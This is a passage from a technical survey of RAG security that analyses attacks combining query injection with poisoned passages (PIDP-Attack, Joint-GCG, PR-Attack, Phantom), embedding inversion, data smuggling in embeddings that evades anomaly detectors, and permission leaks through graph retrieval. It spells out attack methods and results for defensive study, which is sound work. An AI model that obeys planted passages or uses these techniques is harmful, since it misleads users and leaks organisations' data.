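| Disinformation Attack | None | False articles for each known query | 84.3% | 94.2% | 86.5% | 88.3% |
| GGPP | Optimised prefix | False evidence for each known query | 80.4% | 93.0% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
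| GCG | Optimised suffix | None | 0% | 9.4% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Query-agnostic poisoning | None | One fixed set for all queries | 0% | 5.6% | 0% | 1.9% |

GGPP searches for a prefix that steers retrieval towards the attacker's passages. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) repeatedly swaps tokens in a string to make a chosen output more likely.

To measure the risk without mitigation, the prompt template deliberately did not mark retrieved text as untrusted or separate it from instructions. The table leaves out some models that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested. PIDP-Attack did worse than PoisonedRAG on some of those, and some safety-oriented models refused under every attack. The 98.1% therefore applies to an unprotected system running a model that readily follows instructions.

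### Which of these attacks are parts of PIDP-Attack?

PIDP-Attack's six-point lead over PoisonedRAG doesn't measure how its parts interact, because PoisonedRAG is a rival attack, not one of those parts. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker must know each query in advance to copy it into the planted passages. The survey by Xu and colleagues also separates attacks on a fixed set of known queries, including PoisonedRAG, from attacks on unknown future ones. PIDP-Attack's main advantage over PoisonedRAG is convenience, because it uses the same five passages for every query, while PoisonedRAG needs five new ones for each.

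The two attacks also had different targets in this comparison. PoisonedRAG had a separate false answer for each query, but PIDP-Attack used a single target question per dataset. On MS MARCO, the question was the date of Groundhog Day and the false answer was March 15. The hundred queries therefore all tested the same false fact. The results show that the attack works with many user queries, but they are little evidence of how well it would work with other target questions.

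Testing the parts of PIDP-Attack separately would mean using its suffix with a clean collection and its planted passages with unaltered queries. GCG and query-agnostic poisoning only approximate these tests. GCG uses a different suffix, a string of 20 tokens optimised against one Qwen model, and the query-agnostic baseline uses different planted passages.

Even the small success rates of these two baselines may not come from the attacks. Both scored zero on NQ and MS MARCO, so their averages come entirely from HotpotQA, where the target answer was "yes". Some HotpotQA questions are yes-or-no questions, and a correct "yes" to one of them counts as a successful attack. The query-agnostic passages hardly ever reached the context on HotpotQA, so that baseline's 5.6% probably comes from chance matches. A run with no attack would have settled this, but the paper doesn't report one.

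Wang, Liu and colleagues did test the PIDP suffix with a clean collection, a condition they call Clean-RAG. Their overview lists it at 45.8%, next to the figures in the table above. That number comes from a looser test on three models. A response counted if it contained the false answer or any significant word from the target question. The nine results behind the average range from 0% to 98%:

| Model | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
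|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 41% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 98% | 15% |

The looser test probably measures phrasing as much as obedience. If a model obeys the suffix, the reply "February 2" counts as a failure, but "Groundhog Day is February 2" counts as a success. Both replies give the true date, which the attacker didn't want. Wang, Liu and colleagues say that strict scoring often gives almost zero without poison, but they publish no strict figures for this condition. They used strict scoring when they varied the number of planted passages from one to five, and a test with zero passages would have supplied the missing figure.

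If both parts score close to zero on NQ and MS MARCO, as seems likely, the excess is over 90 points on each. The interaction is then very large, but it follows from the attacker's goal. The attack needs the suffix because hardly anyone would otherwise ask about Groundhog Day, and it needs the planted passages because the collection would otherwise give the true date. It resembles MITRE's "composites", in which removing any one weakness stops the exploit. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this goal needs both kinds of access, but it doesn't show that changing queries makes poisoning more effective in general. GGPP, which also changes the query and plants passages, scored nine points below PoisonedRAG.

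### Fewer planted passages but more successes

On MS MARCO, PIDP-Attack got fewer of its passages into the context than PoisonedRAG did, with retrieval F1-scores of 0.836 and 0.884. With five passages planted and five retrieved, F1 equals the share of the context that the attacker controls, so PIDP-Attack averaged about 4.2 passages out of five and PoisonedRAG about 4.4. PIDP-Attack still had a higher attack success rate on all eight models, by 5 to 12 percentage points.

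One explanation is that the suffix and the poisoned passages interact during generation as well as retrieval. PoisonedRAG's passages have to compete with any clean passages that answer the user's question correctly. Under PIDP-Attack, the model receives an instruction to answer S instead of the user's question, so a correct passage about the user's question no longer contradicts the false answer.

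However, the two attacks may also have spread their passages differently across queries, which an average F1 would not show. Suppose PoisonedRAG got all five passages into the context for 88% of queries and none for the rest. Its F1 would be 0.88, but it would have no chance of succeeding on 12% of queries. If PIDP-Attack got four passages into the context for every query, its F1 would be only 0.80, but the model would always see the false answer. Using Groundhog Day as the only target may also have helped PIDP-Attack. To separate these explanations, researchers could put the same number of planted passages in the context every time and run the model with and without the suffix.

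MS MARCO was also the dataset on which the number of planted passages mattered most. On NQ and HotpotQA, two passages were enough for an ASR above 95% with the Llama and Qwen models, while on MS MARCO the ASR rose from about 30% with one passage to over 90% with five. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the failures with one passage to poor retrieval and cite an F1 below 0.30. But when one passage is planted and five are retrieved, F1 can't exceed 0.33 even if the search returns the planted passage every time, so a value just under 0.30 would mean that retrieval usually worked. Retrieving more passages sometimes weakened the attack. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR on MS MARCO fell from 97% at five retrieved passages to 82% at ten.

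### Does an attacker who can rewrite queries need the poison?

An attacker who can append a question to every query could also append a false statement. The fraudster could put the account number directly in the suffix, without having to get documents into the collection. Wang, Liu and colleagues did not test this. A compromised proxy may also be able to change the response on its way back, and the attacker would then need neither the poisoned documents nor the injection.

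The planted passages do have some advantages in credibility and concealment, which attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure. A false answer that comes from a document can cite it, so it looks better supported than one without a source. The suffix contains no false claim for a filter to find. The attacker can also change the answer later by adding new documents, without modifying the compromised plugin.

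A human reader would probably notice most of the attacks that count as successes. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks which acts passed in 2010 and the system replies "Michael Bay", the false answer to a question about who directed *Inception*. Similarly, a technician who asks about a pump and receives a bank account number would be confused and unlikely to send money to it. The attack seems more dangerous where software uses the answer without a person reading it, or where users already ask questions close to the target question. An accounts clerk asking about a refund might well accept the false account number. But in that case the fraudster could have predicted the clerk's question and planted a passage for it, without altering any queries.

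### Joint-GCG and the two jobs of a planted passage

*Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) optimises a single planted passage both to rank well and to steer the answer, so the attack enters only through the collection. It starts with black-box PoisonedRAG passages, adds 32 tokens and improves those tokens over 64 steps.

Ordinary GCG chooses token swaps that make the model more likely to give the wrong answer, even if they lower the passage's rank. Joint-GCG also calculates which swaps would raise the similarity to the question. Because the retriever and the language model divide text into different tokens, it first converts the retriever's gradient into the language model's tokens. It then combines the two gradients:

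$$G_{\text{joint}}=(1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{gen}}+\alpha\,G_{\text{ret}}$$

The weight α depends on how far the planted passage is ahead of the best clean passage. The published formula increases the retriever's weight as this lead grows, which is odd because a passage that already ranks first should need less help.

With Llama 3 8B as the model and one planted passage per question, the results were:

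| Retriever and dataset | Retrieved, generator only | Retrieved, joint | ASR, no optimisation | ASR, generator only | ASR, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, NQ | 72% | 99% | 50% | 72% | 92% |
| Contriever, MS MARCO | 96% | 100% | 51% | 90% | 94% |
| Contriever, HotpotQA | 94% | 100% | 59% | 90% | 97% |
| BGE, NQ | 96% | 100% | 39% | 93% | 93% |
| BGE, MS MARCO | 74% | 99% | 31% | 68% | 87% |
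| BGE, HotpotQA | 100% | 100% | 46% | 98% | 99% |

Joint optimisation raises the attack success rate (ASR) by about 20 points where the generator-only passage often misses the top five results, and by very little elsewhere. The gain clearly comes from retrieval, and the passages don't seem to become more persuasive. With Contriever on NQ, the generator-only passage reached the model for 72% of questions and the ASR was also 72%, so the attack succeeded nearly every time the model saw the passage. With joint optimisation, the passage reached the model for 99% of questions and the ASR was 92%. The attack therefore succeeded slightly less often when the model saw the passage, possibly because the additional questions were harder.

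Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't report results for passages optimised for the retriever alone, so the excess over the two separate optimisations is unknown. Their ablation does cover all four combinations of two steps within Joint-GCG. The attack takes retrieval into account when it uses the combined gradient to propose token swaps, and again when it picks the best candidate. On NQ with Contriever and Llama 3, the ASR was 72% with neither step, 87% with the gradient alone, 91% with the selection step alone and 92% with both. The excess is 92 − 87 − 91 + 72 = −14 points. The two steps largely substitute for each other, and checking the retrieval score before accepting a swap provides nearly all the benefit.

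Joint-GCG requires the internal parameters of both models, and its advantage shrinks when the attacker knows less. Against GPT-4o, passages optimised on open models had an ASR only about two points higher than unoptimised ones. Joint-GCG also uses the system's real search results during optimisation. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues replaced these with invented documents, the ASR on MS MARCO with Contriever and Llama 3 fell from 94% to 62%, compared with 51% for unoptimised passages.

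### Attacks that wait for a trigger

Some combined attacks are designed to control when the wrong answer appears. *PR-Attack* (Jiao, Wang and Yang, 2025) assumes an attacker who supplies ready-made prompts, for example through an online prompt marketplace, and plants one text for each target question. The model gives the false answer when the prompt contains a rare trigger word and the correct answer otherwise. In the paper's example, an attacker waits until after an earthquake and then makes the system say nuclear testing caused it.

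PR-Attack's prompt includes 15 trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in place of ordinary words. The attacker alternates between improving the planted texts and training the soft prompt, keeping the other fixed each time. In tests on six models with one to seven billion parameters, the attack success rate was 91–100%, averaging 97.2%. Wang, Liu and colleagues list the same average for PR-Attack in their overview, so they probably copied it. If so, PIDP-Attack's one-point lead comes from comparing results on different models with different numbers of planted texts.

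Jiao and colleagues also compare PR-Attack with rival attacks. Prompt poisoning succeeded 46% of the time on average, and PoisonedRAG succeeded 71% of the time with a single planted text. Prompt poisoning's success rate ranged from 8% to 88% depending on the model and dataset, which suggests that for some models, control of the prompt is most of what an attacker needs.

When the trigger was absent, accuracy was 84–97%, so the planted text and soft prompt seldom cause harm without it. This was higher than the same system's accuracy with no attack, probably because the attacker trained the soft prompt to answer those same questions correctly. The experiments didn't test the trigger and soft prompt with a clean collection. The soft prompt might produce some of the false answers without any planted text, because its training also rewarded them. The experiments do show that the attacker can switch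 the false answers on and off with the trigger.

*DenialRAG* (2026) points out that triggers which the attacker must insert into the query require a different capability from planting documents. Phantom avoids this requirement because its triggers are words that users type themselves, such as the name of a brand or a celebrity. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, build one passage from three strings. The first gets the passage retrieved, the second weakens the model's resistance and the third is a command. The attacker optimises the first string by minimising

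$$L_{\text{ret}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{sim}(p,q_j)-\mathrm{sim}(p,q_j\oplus t)\Big]$$

where p is the passage without the second string, $q_j$ is an ordinary question and t is the trigger. The loss is low when the passage resembles questions with the trigger and doesn't resemble the same questions without it. Simply repeating the trigger word in the passage never got it into the top results. The optimised passage missed the top five for at most 11% of questions containing the trigger in the main tests.

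Phantom's results show why attack results should be compared with a baseline without the attack. When the attack aimed to cause refusals, Gemma-7B refused 67% of questions about Spotify, but it also refused 57% without the attack. Llama 3 8B's refusals of questions about Netflix rose from 12% to 93%. When the attack aimed to produce a hostile opinion of the trigger, such opinions appeared in 0% of responses without the attack and 80–96% with it.

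Chaudhari and colleagues also measured what the second string adds to the command, which is the closest they come to testing the parts separately:

| Goal and model | Command alone | Command with the second string |
|---|---|---|
| Insult the user, Vicuna-7B | 0% | 52% |
| Threaten the user, Llama 3 8B | 0% | 28% |
| Send an email through a tool, Llama 3 8B | 55% | 64% |

The second string alone contains no command, so it would presumably achieve none of these goals. If so, the excess is about 52, 28 and 9 points. The combination adds most where safety training makes the model reject the plain command. Llama 3 usually did not reject the command to send an email, so most of that attack's success did not depend on the second string. Chaudhari and colleagues also omitted the string when they attacked Chat with RTX, NVIDIA's application for running RAG on a personal computer. A single planted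 document still made the application express hatred of Xbox and, in a separate test, print the retrieved emails.

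## What can an attacker do with leaked embeddings?

An attacker who plants passages usually has to guess what the collection contains and how people phrase their questions. A stolen copy of the embeddings removes some of that guesswork and may also reveal what the documents say.

An attacker often needs no special technique, because a vector database usually stores the chunks' text alongside their embeddings. Anyone who gets in through an open port, a stolen key or a misplaced backup can read that text. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, links leaks of the collection to unsafe storage in particular. In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) surveyed seven vector stores and found that all five purpose-built databases (Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus and Chroma) support authentication. If one of them accepts unauthenticated connections from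 the internet, the operator has probably configured it badly. Wanger says that database credentials do leak, but gives no measurements for that case.

Embedding inversion matters when an attacker gets the embeddings without the text. Some companies keep their documents in-house and send only embeddings to a hosted database, an arrangement examined in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023). Others may store only embeddings to comply with data-minimisation policies, as *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) points out, and assume that nobody can turn them back into text.

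### Guess, embed, compare, correct

In the standard setting, the attacker holds a stolen embedding e and can send any text to the embedding model E that produced it, for example through a commercial API. The aim is to find the text whose embedding is closest to e:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_x\ \cos\big(E(x),\,e\big)$$

Because there are far too many possible texts to try them all, early attacks such as Li and colleagues' 2023 generative embedding inversion attack used a model trained to write the text directly from its embedding. When Morris and colleagues ran this kind of model on 32-token Wikipedia passages, it got roughly half the words right and reproduced no passage exactly.

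Their own method, vec2text, adds a loop. Suppose the stolen embedding belongs to the sentence "Refunds for faulty pumps take thirty days."

1. A first model reads e and makes a guess, such as "Returns of broken pumps take a month."
2. The attacker sends the guess to E and gets back its embedding, ê.
3. Subtracting ê from e shows how far off the guess is, and in which direction.
4. A second model, the corrector, reads both embeddings, the difference and the words of the guess, and writes a new guess, such as "Refunds for broken pumps take thirty days."

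The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4. If $x^{(t)}$ is the guess after t corrections, the corrector draws the next one from

$$p\big(x^{(t+1)}\mid e,\ \hat e^{(t)},\ e-\hat e^{(t)},\ x^{(t)}\big),\qquad \hat e^{(t)}=E\big(x^{(t)}\big)$$

Two different texts almost never share an embedding, so a cosine of exactly 1 tells the attacker that the guess is the original.

The table shows how often vec2text recovered a passage word for word. In the last column, the attacker keeps several guesses in each round and continues with those closest to the target.

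| Embedding model and texts | Average length | 1 round | 50 rounds | 50 rounds, several guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 0% | 41% | 92% |
| OpenAI ada-002, web passages | 32 tokens | 5% | 15% | 61% |
| OpenAI ada-002, web passages | 81 tokens | 1% | 3% | 8% |

Later papers usually repeat the 92% figure, but it applies to texts of about two dozen words. RAG chunks are often a few hundred words long, and exact recovery had already dropped to 8% at 81 tokens. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproducibility study, got similar results for a single round. Its reconstructions scored 79 on word overlap for GTR-base, compared with 80 in the original, and 71 for OpenAI's model, compared with 77.

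A reconstruction with mistakes can still do harm. Morris and colleagues also inverted embeddings of 32-token extracts from hospital notes into which other researchers had inserted fake patient names. They recovered 26% of the extracts exactly, but got the patient's full name right in 89%.

Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text against two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long, and allowed five rounds with one guess at a time. The exact-match rates, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces, included:

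| Texts | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions to a chatbot | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Instructions about health | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |

Short code snippets were the hardest to recover. The high recovery rates for health text may come partly from stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes warn against applying those rates to clinical notes. They trained each attack only once, so the ranking of the three models is tentative. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, which many attackers could afford.

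Sixty to eighty characters is about the length of a question to an assistant. If a system caches or logs the embeddings of users' questions, an attacker may therefore be able to recover the questions word for word more easily than the chunks. The questions can also be more sensitive than the documents. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) gives the example of a homework assistant that searches public material, where a pupil might mention a relative's illness in a question.

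### Attacks that need less access

Vec2text needs a new pair of models for every embedding model it attacks, and the original version was trained on five million texts and their embeddings. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced ZSInvert, which doesn't need new models for each embedding model. It uses an ordinary language model to propose the next few words of a text, embeds each candidate and keeps those closest to the stolen embedding. The language model is then prompted for sentences similar to the best result, and the search is repeated. A separate model, trained once and reused for every embedding model, combines the attempts into a final text. The attacker still has to query the attacked embedding model, but inverting one passage takes about 90 seconds on a single graphics card.

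ZSInvert recovers the gist more than the wording. On 32-token web passages, the word-overlap score (F1) was 50–60 out of 100. One passage said that removing a 45-foot tree costs around $450, and the reconstruction had the height and price right but phrased the rest differently. The score varied little with length, from 48 to 53 for texts of 16 to 128 tokens. On extracts from the Enron emails, GPT-4 judged that 82–92% of the reconstructions revealed some information about the original, but a reconstruction could meet that standard by getting only the subject right.

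Adding random noise to stored embeddings protects them better against vec2text than against ZSInvert. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced search quality by 2% and vec2text's reconstruction score by 87%. ZSInvert still scored 50–60 at the same noise level. *ALGEN* (2025), which describes an attack that needs only a few leaked embeddings, reports that no defence it tested kept embeddings both private and useful. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trains a model to remove the noise before inversion.

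An attacker who cannot query the embedding model, or doesn't know which one it is, has to work from the stolen embeddings alone. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces vec2vec, a translator that converts the stolen embeddings into those of a model the attacker owns. The attacker has no text embedded by both models, so the translator has to learn from two unrelated sets of embeddings. This is possible because texts that are close together in one model's embeddings tend to be close in another's.

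Vec2vec passes an embedding u through three networks. $A_1$ converts it from the unknown model's format into a shared one, T processes it there, and $B_2$ converts the result into the attacker's format:

$$F(u)=B_2\big(T(A_1(u))\big)$$

Training rewards translated embeddings that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, that match the original embedding when translated back, and that preserve the similarities between texts. When Jha and colleagues removed either of the last two rewards in one test, the share of texts whose translated embedding was closest to the correct target fell from 91% to zero.

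Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two sets of a million embeddings, made from different 64-token texts in Natural Questions. On new texts from the same source, the translated embedding was closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others in 82–100% of cases. On medical records, the rate was 1–60% for pairs of models built on different underlying networks. For the same pairs, an attacker allowed ten guesses from a list of 2,673 disease descriptions named at least one correct disease for 9–36% of patients, compared with 3–20% without translation. They then applied ZSInvert to translated embeddings of 50 Enron emails. For the best pair of models, GPT-4o classified 80% of the reconstructions as revealing some information, such as a company name or a lunch order, but the wording was usually far from the original.

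These tests gave the attacker an advantage that a real thief might lack. The translators were trained on a million Wikipedia-based embeddings from the supposedly unknown model before they were tested on medical records or emails. A thief with only a hospital's embeddings would have to train on those and match them against texts from elsewhere. The thief would also need many embeddings. With 50,000 from the unknown model, the translation was closest to the right target 81% of the time, but with 10,000 this fell to 1%. A firm like the heating company, with a few thousand chunks, would probably be safe from this version of the attack.

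Alternatively, the attacker might be able to identify the model from outside. Raelijohn and colleagues send a question to a system that searches public documents, then run the same question over their own copy of the documents with each candidate model. They compare the two sets of retrieved documents:

$$J=\frac{|S_{\text{system}}\cap S_{\text{candidate}}|}{|S_{\text{system}}\cup S_{\text{candidate}}|}$$

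If two sets of three retrieved documents share two documents, their Jaccard similarity (J) is 2/4, or 0.5. The right model should give J = 1 every time, so a lower value rules a candidate out. In a test with 13 open models, any one of eleven strings of random letters was enough to rule out every wrong candidate. The method requires a system that shows its retrieved documents, a copy of the collection and a candidate list that includes the right model. A reranker complicates the comparison because even the right candidate may then return different documents. Raelijohn and colleagues compare six earlier inversion attacks in a table and conclude that all of them need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. The table omits Vec2vec, which needs neither.

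### From stolen embeddings to other attacks

Recovering the text is already a breach, and it also shows the attacker what the collection covers. An attacker who knows that the heating company stores refund instructions, and roughly how they are worded, can write a more convincing false version. For the refund fraud, it would help to know whether inversion recovers details such as account numbers, but Elaasar and Lopes did not measure numbers separately.

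An attacker can get some of the most useful information for planting passages without inverting the embeddings. Chang and colleagues' attacker didn't know what score a planted passage had to beat. With the stolen embeddings and access to the embedding model, an attacker can embed any question and calculate that score. Suppose it is 0.81 for a question about return periods and 0.62 for one about refund accounts. The attacker would choose the second question because its score is easier to beat, and could check that the planted passage scores above 0.62 before sending anything.

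A stolen query embedding is useful in a similar way. Inversion and finding a trigger fragment both involve searching for text whose embedding is close to a target. ZSInvert adapts a method that its developers had designed partly for poisoning retrieval. An attacker could therefore craft a passage whose embedding is close to the stolen embedding of a clerk's question without first working out what the clerk typed.

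An attacker can also use stolen embeddings to test whether a particular document is in the system, which is called membership inference. They embed the document and look for a match, provided they split it into the same chunks as the system did. Different texts very rarely share an embedding, so an exact match is almost conclusive.

Without the embeddings, the attacker has to judge from the system's answers whether a record is in the database. Bodea and colleagues note that retrieval can make this easier, since an answer may depend on a single record. But false alarms are a greater problem here. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 names against a hospital's assistant, and 100 of them belong to patients. A test that detects 90% of patients and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 90 patients and 495 other people, so only about 15% of the flagged names would be right.

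Researchers have tested some of these steps together, while others follow only by argument:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Stolen embeddings to text, with access to the model | Tested by Morris and colleagues and others |
| Embeddings from an unknown model to translated embeddings to gist | Tested as one chain by Jha and colleagues |
| Retrieved documents to the name of the embedding model | Tested by Raelijohn and colleagues |
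| Name of the model to inversion, poisoning or membership inference | Raelijohn and colleagues cite the later attacks but did not run them |
| Stolen embeddings to a planted passage that ranks | Inferred; the inversion experiments above stopped at recovered text |

It seems fairly safe to infer that an attacker with leaked embeddings could predict how a planted passage would rank, because the attacker can repeat the ranking calculation exactly. A reranker or a second search method would make the prediction less certain. It is harder to say how much a leak would raise the attack success rate, since Chang and colleagues' triggers already ranked high enough on most collections without one.

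### Hiding data inside embeddings

Embeddings can also carry data out of a company. In VectorSmuggle, an insider slightly alters embeddings before the system stores them to encode a hidden message. An accomplice then decodes the message from the stored embeddings, for example in a backup. The attack requires write access to the ingestion pipeline as well as read access to the store. The main method also requires the accomplice to have the original embeddings for comparison, so this method suits documents that the insider wrote or already has.

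An insider with that much access could copy the database instead, but Wanger argues that a large export would attract attention, while altered embeddings would leave in routine traffic. Data-loss-prevention software scans documents for sensitive content but doesn't interpret embeddings.

Wanger altered embeddings in several ways and tested whether two standard anomaly detectors could identify them. Wanger trained both detectors on 27 clean embeddings, then used them to score 41 others before and after alteration. The AUC in the table is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen altered embedding as more anomalous than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. All rows use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

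| Change | Cosine with the original | AUC, Isolation Forest | AUC, One-Class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Stronger noise | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Same fixed amount added to every embedding | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Very small rotation | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rotation carrying 64 bytes | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Rotation carrying 256 bytes | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Rotation carrying 1,920 bytes | −0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

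A rotation changes an embedding's direction but not its length. If the insider rotates every embedding in the same way, the angles between them also stay the same. Wanger argues that these detectors miss rotations because they rely on properties like these. In a test on artificial embeddings scattered evenly in all directions, the detectors missed even large rotations. But real embeddings cluster in particular regions, and the detectors can catch a large rotation because it moves the embeddings out of those regions.

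The very small rotation went undetected with all five embedding models and all three collections that Wanger tried, but its size may explain this as much as its geometry. With one open model, nomic-embed-text, noise and fixed additions also went undetected when they moved the embeddings that little. Rotation still has some advantage when the embeddings move further. At a cosine of 0.98 it was close to undetectable, while noise at 0.96 gave the better detector an AUC of 0.80.

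An insider could therefore hide only a small amount of data in each embedding without being detected. Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* reports a theoretical ceiling of 1,920 bytes per embedding, but doesn't mention that an embedding carrying that much no longer resembles the original and search stops working. On 16,763 chunks of medical text, the better detector had an AUC of 0.83 at 64 bytes and 0.99 at 128. Wanger attributes this to the detector's larger training set of 6,705 examples, but these embeddings also had 768 numbers instead of 3,072, so the same message moved each one further. Even 64 bytes is enough for a password or an account number, and an insider could spread a longer message over thousands of embeddings.

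An insider who knows the detector can evade detection more easily. Using full knowledge of the One-Class SVM, Wanger found changes that made both detectors rate the altered embeddings as more normal than the clean ones, while their cosine similarity to the originals stayed above 0.99. He did not test whether embeddings altered this way could also carry a message. He concludes that anomaly detection is useful only as a first filter, and proposes VectorPin, a digital signature on each embedding that would reveal any later change.

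## Can retrieval components that are safe alone leak documents when joined?

A company's assistant can leak documents even if nobody steals the embeddings. The heating company's shared drive and vector database may each enforce their permissions correctly. An employee can still receive restricted text if the two systems have different records of who may read it, or if another component fetches more text after the database has checked permissions.

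### How permissions get lost

On the shared drive, a file usually inherits its permissions from a folder, which grants access to groups such as "finance". If the connector copies only the text, the resulting chunks have no access limits. To keep the limits, the connector must also copy the permissions as labels that the vector database can filter on.

Those labels can go out of date. If a manager moves a salary review from a shared folder to a private one, the drive applies the new access limits at once, but the review's chunks keep their old label until the connector next updates them.

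Labels are also simpler than the access rules they replace. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) gives each item one tenant and one of four sensitivity levels, and notes that real companies also use temporary grants, legal holds and need-to-know exceptions. Text the assistant writes may also lose the restrictions of its sources. If the assistant saves a summary of the finance manager's questions to the ticket archive, restricted figures may get the archive's looser permissions.

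### Filtering before or after the search

Even with correct labels, the order of filtering and search matters. A system can exclude the chunks the user may not read before it searches, or it can search everything, take the top k and then remove the forbidden chunks.

Suppose a fraudster has planted one chunk in a public folder. A warehouse worker then asks the heating company's assistant which account refunds go to, and the retriever returns five chunks (k = 5).

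| Chunk | Search score | May the worker read it? | Filter first | Filter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund accounts (finance) | 0.91 | No | – | Removed |
| Planted chunk with a false account number | 0.89 | Yes | In context | In context |
| Refund approvals (finance) | 0.86 | No | – | Removed |
| Supplier bank details (finance) | 0.84 | No | – | Removed |
| Refund disputes (finance) | 0.81 | No | – | Removed |
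| Returns form: "finance supplies the account number" | 0.77 | Yes | In context | Not retrieved |
| How to pack a pump | 0.74 | Yes | In context | Not retrieved |
| Supplier contacts | 0.70 | Yes | In context | Not retrieved |
| Depot addresses | 0.62 | Yes | In context | Not retrieved |

If the system filters afterwards, the planted chunk is the only context the model receives. Both orders keep finance's text from the worker, so both would pass a test that checks only for leaks.

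If the worker is allowed to read each of the other four chunks with independent probability p, the planted chunk is the only one left with probability (1 − p)⁴, which is 6% for p = 0.5 and 66% for p = 0.1. Permissions are rarely independent, though, because most text about refund accounts comes from finance. An attacker would therefore do best to choose a subject whose genuine documents are nearly all restricted.

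Engineers can reduce the problem by fetching more chunks before filtering. If the user is allowed to read only a tenth of the chunks, the system needs to fetch about fifty to keep five. Filtering first avoids guessing this number, although some vector indexes become slower or miss close matches when a filter excludes most of the collection. Filtering after the reranker also sends finance's restricted chunks to the reranking service and its logs.

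The planted chunk still ranks highest when filtering comes first, but the returns form now appears beside it, and the model might then refer the worker to finance. This would probably help less than the extra passages did in Zhang, Xin and colleagues' benchmark, because those passages contained the true answer, which the worker here isn't allowed to read.

### The confused deputy

A program is a "confused deputy" if it uses its own broad access on behalf of someone with less. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a system's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file.

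An assistant that searches with its own account can make the same mistake. The technician has no access to the salary review, but the assistant does, and it may quote the review in an answer. Searching with the technician's permissions prevents this.

*ConfusedPilot*, a 2024 paper by RoyChowdhury and colleagues, applied the idea to Copilot for Microsoft 365. In one attack, text planted in a company document corrupted Copilot's answers to other employees. In another, the researchers exploited the caching of retrieved content to obtain secret data. The second attack fits Hardy's description more closely, because the attacker gains access to information. In the first, Copilot mainly makes the planted text seem more credible, and checking the reader's permissions wouldn't help if the reader is allowed to open the document.

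### From a permitted chunk to a restricted one

Some systems add a knowledge graph to vector search. The graph's nodes represent chunks and the entities they mention, such as people, companies and products, and its links connect each chunk to its entities. The vector search first returns a few "seed" chunks. The system then follows the links through their entities to other chunks and adds what it finds to the context. This helps with questions whose answer is spread over several documents.

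Suppose the vector database returns a pump manual, correctly, because the technician is allowed to read it. In the graph, the manual links to an engineer it names, and the engineer's node links to a confidential disciplinary letter. If nothing checks permissions as the system follows these links, the letter enters the model's context.

Thornton measured how often this happens. An item x is unauthorised for user u if its sensitivity $\ell_x$ is above the user's clearance $\ell_u$, or if its tenant $t_x$ isn't the user's tenant $t_u$. "Retrieval Pivot Risk" is the share of questions q whose context S(q) contains at least one such item:

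$$\mathrm{RPR}(u)=\Pr_q\big[\exists\,x\in S(q):\ \ell_x>\ell_u\ \text{ or }\ t_x\neq t_u\big]$$

A second measure, Leakage@k, counts the unauthorised items. A severity-weighted version gives more weight to items further above the user's clearance. "Pivot depth" is the number of links from the seed to the nearest unauthorised item.

Thornton used three collections. One was an artificial company archive of 1,000 documents with four tenants. The second held 50,000 Enron emails, with five departments as tenants. The third held 887 sections of annual reports from 20 companies, with four industries as tenants. Vector search alone, with a tenant filter applied first, leaked nothing. Adding the graph changed the results as follows:

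| Collection | Questions with a leak | Unauthorised items per question | Items in context | Items left after a permission check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial company | 95.4% | 16.0 | 110 | 56 |
| Enron | 69.5% | 7.1 | 45 | 25 |
| Annual reports | 8.5% | 0.4 | 39 | 22 |

Every leak had a pivot depth of two, because the graphs join chunks through entities. Thornton's main measure is the absolute difference in leakage, which was 16 to 19 items per question. In the abstract, Thornton also reports that the graph amplifies leakage 160 to 194 times, but that figure means little because vector search leaked nothing and Thornton divided by 0.1 instead of zero. Dividing by 0.01 would have made the figure ten times higher.

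Some of these leaks would do little harm. Thornton labelled 92% of the Enron emails as public, so many of the leaked items were probably routine mail from another department. The annual reports are all public, and the text leaked from them is often just from another industry. The experiment is better evidence that the graph crosses boundaries than of how much damage this would cause.

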